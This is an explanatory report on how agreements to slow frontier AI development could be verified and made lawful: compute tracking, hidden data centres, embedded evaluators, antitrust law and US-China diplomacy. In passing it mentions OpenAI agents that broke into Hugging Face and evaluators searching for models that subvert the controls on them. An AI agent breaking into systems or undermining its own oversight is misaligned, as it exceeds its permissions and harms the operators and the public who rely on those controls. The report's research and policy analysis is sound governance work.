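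A power meter cannot show whether the second promise is being kept, because a chip that generates training data does much the same work as one that answers customers. The last promise is even harder to check. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could check, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor can therefore confirm that a model passed a test without learning whether it is safe.

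*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the most recent survey of methods, compares eight proposals for international agreements that rely on controlling hardware. Inspectors would have to keep known chips within the rules, bring new chips under supervision as factories make them, and find any hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get stricter.

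### Registers of chips and data centres

A register records who owns each AI chip and where it is, starting at the factory. Few companies can make AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips use, so governments could track each new chip to a supervised data centre. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because the register has to start from what their owners declare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI on how much outsiders can find out. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

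It is easier to confirm that declared chips are where their owner says they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates two methods as relatively established: video inspection of data centres, and live video tours in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. The United States could use both methods now to enforce its export controls, which would test them before a treaty depended on them.

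### Records of what the chips did

Companies already log the jobs they run, but a cheating company could falsify its logs. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would then pick one interval at random, repeat the computation, and check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. A made-up record would fail the check. The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run, but needs access to the training data and code, or to a trusted machine that has them.

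Checking declared work after the fact catches false statements about it but misses work that nobody declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The recorder monitors the link instead of the chips, so the two sides do not have to agree on a processor that both trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to show that the declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. Both methods are at the research stage.

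### Hardware that proves or limits a computation

A second processor, sealed in with an AI chip, could also check compliance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe one that could prove what the chip had computed or block computations that broke a rule. Opening the seal would disable the device. Because the processor can report compliance and nothing else, it could check a secret project without exposing it.

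The difficulty is getting rivals to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips would be good enough, because their makers designed them quickly and for lower stakes. The rivals could design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

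Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. The chance would be 95% if 3,000 were sabotaged and about 10% if 100 were. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

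Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but a highly secure one would take longer. Neither would help with the millions of chips that companies have already installed, unless governments retrofitted those chips or kept them under separate guard.

### Inspectors and employees

On-site inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding form of audit combines surprise visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, and the experts who defined it say it is not yet feasible. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the parties can agree to switch it off, since checking that a building draws no power is much easier than checking a computation.

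Employees may know about sites that inspectors would otherwise miss. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would protect whistleblowers, and four would use interviews or human intelligence. These methods need no new technology, but nobody can say in advance how well they will work. Thousands of people kept the Soviet biological weapons programme secret for years. A small site employs fewer people who might talk, and a project that relied on AI agents might need fewer still.

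### National intelligence

Governments can look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute) draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Buildings that small rarely need cooling towers, so the towers stand out in satellite images. In one test, a program that classifies such images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with how smaller sites look. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

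Smaller data centres are also harder to find because there are more buildings they could be mistaken for. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. Electricity records could narrow the search, but only if the local utility helped. Koopmanschap and Barten say a state might hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s by disguising it, but they add that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect.

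Whether a small site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. In the surveyed proposals that set such a limit, it ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three of these limits if its chips ran at about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Ceiling on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
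| 10²⁴ operations | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellite monitoring could probably enforce the loosest proposed compute ceiling, because exceeding it within a year takes a site the size of a large factory. It could not enforce the strictest, because a developer could exceed that in a month at a site that looks like a supermarket. Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest ceiling, would also monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the size that satellites reliably find. Enforcing that rule would have to rely on registers and informants. Enforcement will get harder as algorithms improve, because dangerous models will need less compute and the ceiling will have to fall.

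### A hidden site, worked through

Suppose two countries agree that neither will use more than 100,000 H100s for capability research, and one of them secretly adds 100,000 more. At the ratios above, the hidden site needs about 100 MW of power, about 20,000 square metres of floor, and about a tenth of the chips that nobody can account for. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the cheater's research is 1.41 times as fast. After a year, the cheater has made 17 months' progress and leads by five months.

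A stricter limit makes smaller sites worth hiding. If the ceiling were 100,000 H100s, a hidden site of 10,000 would gain a cheater only about 18 days in a year, but the same site would gain five months if the ceiling were 10,000.

No study has measured how long such a site could escape notice, so the table covers several assumed monthly chances of discovery. It uses the payoffs from Gan's example: 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for getting caught in time. Here, cheating succeeds if the site stays hidden for the full year.

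| Chance of discovery each month | Time by which discovery is an even bet | Chance of staying hidden for a year | Average payoff from cheating | Compared with complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 months | 89% | 2.95 | +0.45 |
| 3% | 23 months | 69% | 2.53 | +0.03 |
| 5% | 14 months | 54% | 2.19 | −0.31 |
| 10% | 7 months | 28% | 1.62 | −0.88 |

Cheating stops being worthwhile when inspectors have about a 3.1% chance of finding the site each month. At that rate, the site would still have an even chance of going undetected for 22 months, so even slow inspection can remove the incentive to cheat. If the rival needed two months to respond, inspectors would have only ten months to find the site, and the monthly chance would have to be 3.8%.

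To gain the same five-month lead sooner, in half a year, the cheater would need about 236,000 hidden H100s. Inspectors would then need a detection rate of 6.2% a month, but the site would use as much power as a small city.

A cheater might do better to scatter the chips across several sites, although inspectors need to find only one to expose the scheme. If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of being found in a given month, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 9.6%. So splitting a site into ten helps only if each part is less than about a tenth as likely to be found as the whole, which could be true of sites too small for satellites to pick out. Distance between sites slows down a single large training run, but much capability research consists of separate experiments that can run in different places. A ceiling on research compute may therefore be easier to evade than a ceiling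 on the size of a run.

### Evaluators inside the companies

No agreement on AI uses this hardware yet. Companies have instead adopted embedded evaluators, which are suited to checking promises that leave no physical trace. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outsiders used to test a model just before release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, and much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to problems.

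The terms of outside evaluation differ between companies. At Anthropic, METR's staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish their conclusions without the company's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

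According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI set up pilots in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that it has six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. The assessors publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research also has the right to tell the public about the limits on its work.

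Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors. The pilot's fixed scope is a bigger obstacle to checking a limit on pace than its short duration, because an assessor whose task is to review alignment tests has no reason to see how much compute goes to research.

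### What METR could establish

METR has reviewed Anthropic with two different levels of access, which gives some idea of what each level can achieve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, without embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

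Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain most of the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, a reason that will no longer hold as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared, so access to a private document let outsiders correct the public picture.

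In a second, deeper study, METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. The staff saw internal data on performance, compute and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

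METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

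Access again showed that what the company told the public differed from what it believed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research, while the private report described a larger speedup as plausible. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

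The wide range of these estimates is a problem for an agreement on pace. If a rule took effect when research reached twice its old speed, a team with eleven weeks of deep access could not have been certain whether Anthropic had triggered it. Counting the chips used for research, or checking which model did the work, would give a clearer answer. This favours rules about inputs over rules about how fast a company is improving.

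METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed the ties itself, and its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that they have not silenced it. Unlike a bank examiner, however, METR depends on the company's goodwill for access. No company has yet promised a limit on pace, so evaluators have been assessing risk rather than compliance with such a limit.

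### Inspection without giving away secrets

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its November conclusions. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same, but rivals who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgment.

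METR responded by negotiating the right to say when the company had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered less in METR's first exercise of this kind, in early 2026, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, with a few stated exceptions, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. An evaluator with access to several competitors could vouch for each of them to the others.

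That works only if all sides trust the evaluator. China is unlikely to accept the word of an American nonprofit, or the United States that of a Chinese one. Secrecy can be an even greater obstacle between governments, because an inspector who counts chips in a military data centre also learns where to aim a missile or a cyberattack. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An agreement that exempted military sites would avoid this problem but leave an obvious place to cheat.

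The technical proposals are designed to limit what an inspector learns. A sealed processor can report only whether a rule was kept. A training record can stay on the developer's premises while a machine that both sides have examined repeats part of the training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one resident observer from each major bloc in the factories that make such devices, so that no side depends on another's report. Each method replaces trust in the rival with trust in a device or an inspector, and building that trust takes time. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

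## Antitrust law and the power to impose a common rule

Companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they could check that their rivals had done so. Antitrust law protects customers by stopping competitors from agreeing not to compete, and developing AI more slowly is a way of competing less. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that verification adds to the problem, because the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove that competitors had made a deal.

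### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, whatever the reason for them. They judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

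A joint slowdown resembles a limit on output, because the companies agree to develop or release less than they otherwise would. Courts sometimes review such limits case by case. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on rules, but it still struck the limits down. AI companies would find it hard to make the same argument, since they can build models without agreeing on anything.

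Even under case-by-case review, a court might strike down an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and judges could not exempt an industry that considered its work too dangerous for competition. Felstead allows that a court might see AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product, although a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer.

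The federal government, state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The subscribers claim that the executives' public replies to the essay were part of an illegal agreement, which they trace to the employees' statement in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation.

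The case looks weak on the public record. Similar statements do not prove an agreement, and the only specific step a rival promised to copy was admitting evaluators, which does not limit development. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from talking to each other.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though the case did not involve prices.

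The treaty exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market. A joint testing programme could meet all four conditions. A halt by every leading company would meet the first only if safety counts as progress, and would probably fail the last.

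Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for an exemption from EU competition law. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and the only soft safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. The European Commission can still give informal guidance on novel questions. An American antitrust waiver would have no force in Europe, so companies that sell in both markets need an agreement that is lawful in both.

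### From shared findings to an agreed halt

The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. The table draws mainly on *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

| Joint action | Risk under American law | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings, such as incident reports | Low | Revealing prices, customers or release dates |
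| Testing each other's models | Low | Learning a rival's plans from an unreleased model |
| Setting common safety standards | Low to moderate | A standard that shuts out smaller rivals |
| Agreeing on a waiting period before using or releasing new models | High | A long wait, or one unconnected to any test |
| Agreeing to halt development | Highest | No end date, or no independent judge of when to resume |

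Companies already do some of the things near the top. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's public models. The waiting period ranks just below the halt because a short delay is easier to defend in a case-by-case review. But if a court treated the waiting period as a limit on output, its length would not matter.

Felstead also compares four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then pause similar work. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement. The risk is considerable if the companies sign a contract with each other, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If the law requires the pause, there is no antitrust violation.

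These differences help explain why Altman and Amodei disagree about whether to wait for the government. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to begin, and he is probably right about evaluators, testing and most work on standards. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Amodei wrote that some coordination that would matter for pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support, which fits the last two rows. However, the "narrow waiver" he requested was for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and permission to discuss a limit would not necessarily make it legal to adopt one.

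Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would have to agree to accept its help, and Felstead thinks a court could treat that agreement as a limit on output.

### A 60-day wait agreed by three companies

Suppose three leading American developers sign a contract. None will release a new model, or use it for AI research, until 60 days after a shared evaluator has tested it. If one company's model fails, the other two stop work on similar models until the evaluator is satisfied. A company that breaks the contract pays the others a penalty.

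A court would first ask whether the companies had agreed on anything, and the contract proves they did. If each company had adopted a 60-day wait on its own after reading about the others, a plaintiff would have needed evidence of an understanding between them.

The court would then decide whether the contract was automatically illegal. A plaintiff would argue that the contract delays products all three companies would otherwise sell. The companies could answer that an independent evaluator applies fixed criteria, and that courts have too little experience with such arrangements to condemn them without a closer look. Felstead thinks this argument is plausible for a shared auditor. The second clause weakens the argument, because a company would have to stop work on a model that had failed no test.

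In a case-by-case review, the customers would point to the improvements they had to wait for. After *Professional Engineers*, the companies could not simply reply that competition was dangerous. They could argue that independent testing benefits competition by making models more reliable and therefore more valuable to buyers. The court might then ask whether testing would achieve this without a joint delay. The companies could probably defend the tests, and perhaps a wait long enough to complete them, but they would struggle to defend the second clause.

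If the three companies lost the case and the delay had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the damages would be $720 million, three times the subscribers' loss of $240 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole amount.

The companies could reduce their antitrust risk by dropping the second clause and the penalty, and letting each company set its own waiting period. But then any of them could leave at any time, and the others would lose the assurance that makes restraint worthwhile in a stag hunt. A conditional commitment also carries antitrust risk. A company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do could face a claim that it invited them to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases over such invitations even when nobody accepted.

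### Ways to make an agreement lawful

The simplest step is to ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which companies describe a plan and the department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) reports that the department announced in July that it was restarting these reviews. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance such as review letters. One noted that agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But a letter states only the department's present intention, and it does not stop states or customers from suing.

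Companies also lack general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The old guidelines would not have helped the leading AI companies much, because together they would probably not have qualified for the safe zones, which covered groups with at most 20% of a market or research projects with at least three independent rivals.

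The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees a case-by-case review for joint research and for bodies that set standards. If participants notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the example would be $240 million instead of $720 million. The act could protect much of the work in the table's first three rows. But it excludes agreements that restrict how participants supply or market their products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a defined danger, have a time limit, and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

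Encouragement from the White House would not by itself protect AI companies from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape the Sherman Act by showing that officials had tacitly approved their scheme. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, however, lets the president formally approve voluntary agreements among companies that help national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Felstead mentions Section 708 only as a subject for future work, but it may suit an agreement on the pace of AI development better than the research statute, because it needs no new law and isn't limited to research. But the president would have to accept that slowing AI development helps national defence, and the Trump administration wants American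 companies to outpace China.

Congress could also create a new exemption. A draft by the Law Reform Institute, modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats, would protect the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" when the purpose is to reduce that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the proposal, but an agreed halt might not count as "assistance", in which case the law would protect the discussions but not the halt itself.

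A statute requiring every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that waited would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The rules that Washington has made

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that this process cannot serve as a common rule because the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a president cannot create such a requirement without authority from an existing law.

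The result was the unpublished framework that the leading companies accepted in August. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. It seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington.

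While the government tests a model, the developer's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to it, which could matter for pacing. If the limit applied to researchers, it would resemble a waiting period of up to 30 days, about twice as long as Anthropic's. But companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, and by then they could already have used them for research.

The government can also act forcefully under existing laws. During the summer, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy objects that the government had published no criteria for such decisions and no process for reinstating a company's models. An order against one company also does not restrain its competitors.

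Three bills would make oversight more formal. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. Its threshold is a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan also sponsors, would put a civilian agency in charge. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. All three were still proposals in August. As of early December, no federal law limits how fast companies may develop AI, and the bills, as De Mooy and Nolan describe them, would not do so either.

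OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. OpenAI's June blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block the model, and that the company could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release. OpenAI would also replace state laws, such as California's SB 53, with a federal framework. Khan warns that this could leave a gap, because the state laws would end before anyone had developed the tests the federal system depends on.

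### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics say the leading companies want to use safety as cover for a cartel. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the companies requested as broad, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption.

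The objection is that an agreement would reduce competition among the leaders, and that costly safety rules could keep newcomers out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the second danger to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell a generic version. Trump has argued almost the opposite, that strong regulation would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

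Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic and that an industry should not design its own regulation. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, because the evaluators would work beside much better-paid company staff without a government to back them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to hold safety talks. These arguments support a rule that the government makes and enforces more than they support letting the companies race.

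Supporters of coordination respond by proposing safeguards. Besides the limits that Felstead would put on a pause, the agencies could keep their power to go to court, and an evaluator could decide when work resumes. An agreement could also exclude prices and sales. A cartel usually profits by selling less, whereas Gan's compute floors would give customers a larger share of compute. Customers would still get better models later.

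Protecting newcomers is harder. OpenAI promises in its blueprint not to burden start-ups or lock in the industry's current structure, but Khan thinks the outcome depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance. A start-up might be exempt for years and then face the full cost of compliance just as it begins to challenge the leaders.

A percentage limit on compute for capability research preserves the leader's advantage, but a fixed ceiling can remove it. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a challenger has 20. If each may use 15% for capability research, the leader uses 15 units and the challenger 3. On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader remains about 2.2 times as fast. If each may use at most 3 units, they are equally fast. A leading company that supported the fixed ceiling would therefore give better evidence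 of its motives than one that supported only the percentage.

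## What governments have agreed with each other

An American law could not bind developers in China, so a common pace would also need an agreement between governments. Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations on AI, and the United States and China have held separate talks. The best way to judge these efforts is to look at what governments put in writing, which ones declined to sign, and what they did next.

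### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Who declined | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No participant | To identify the risks of frontier AI together and base national policies on them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | To work out when a model's risks become severe |
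| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China | United States and Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and ethical |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and growth |

At Bletchley, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They set no limits, but they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries assess the evidence. In Seoul, they planned to have proposals on severe risks ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris declaration did not include them. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not even mention the safety report.

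The Paris organisers had moved safety out of the main programme. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Experts on security threats and company safety frameworks spoke in hotels around the city, while delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

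The Paris AI summit agreement had 58 signatories, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, while the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and ignored national security.

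More governments signed as the promises got weaker. This may be partly because later hosts invited more countries, but it is also the expected result when the least willing participant sets the terms and countries face no penalty for staying out.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris, so their direct talks are a better place to look for a commitment. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November. According to the separate accounts their governments published, the presidents affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

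This is still the clearest AI commitment the two countries have made to each other. They gave up little by making it, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance. But each can quote the other's own document back to it.

The next result came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. The American record is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists what it announced on AI:

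- a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November
- a communication channel between the two governments for AI incidents
- an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers

ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements. When a reporter asked about the new term, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that the two presidents had discussed AI in depth (Beijing News, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). Two months later, the Chinese state news agency still used the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence in reporting Xi's remarks, and used "super intelligence" only in reporting Trump's. The difference in wording hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason not to treat an American list of outcomes as a text both governments agreed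 to.

The incident channel could make an accident less likely to become a conflict, though it would not slow AI development. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Beijing might have taken this for an American attack, and a call from Washington could have prevented a dangerous response. However, Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Washington would also have to know about an incident before it could call, and OpenAI needed about two months to understand what its agents were doing.

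### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, same title).

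China's official account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention the September dialogue or the incident channel, although the dialogue was supposed to meet by November. Yang and Wang wrote it for the state news agency Xinhua, and China's internet regulator republished it. They report Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They report that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

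So far, the agreement on military decisions is known only from Bessent's description of a conversation. No joint text records it, and Beijing has not confirmed it. He may have reported a real exchange that China left out of a short summary. But China published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so a general reluctance to write about military AI does not explain the omission.

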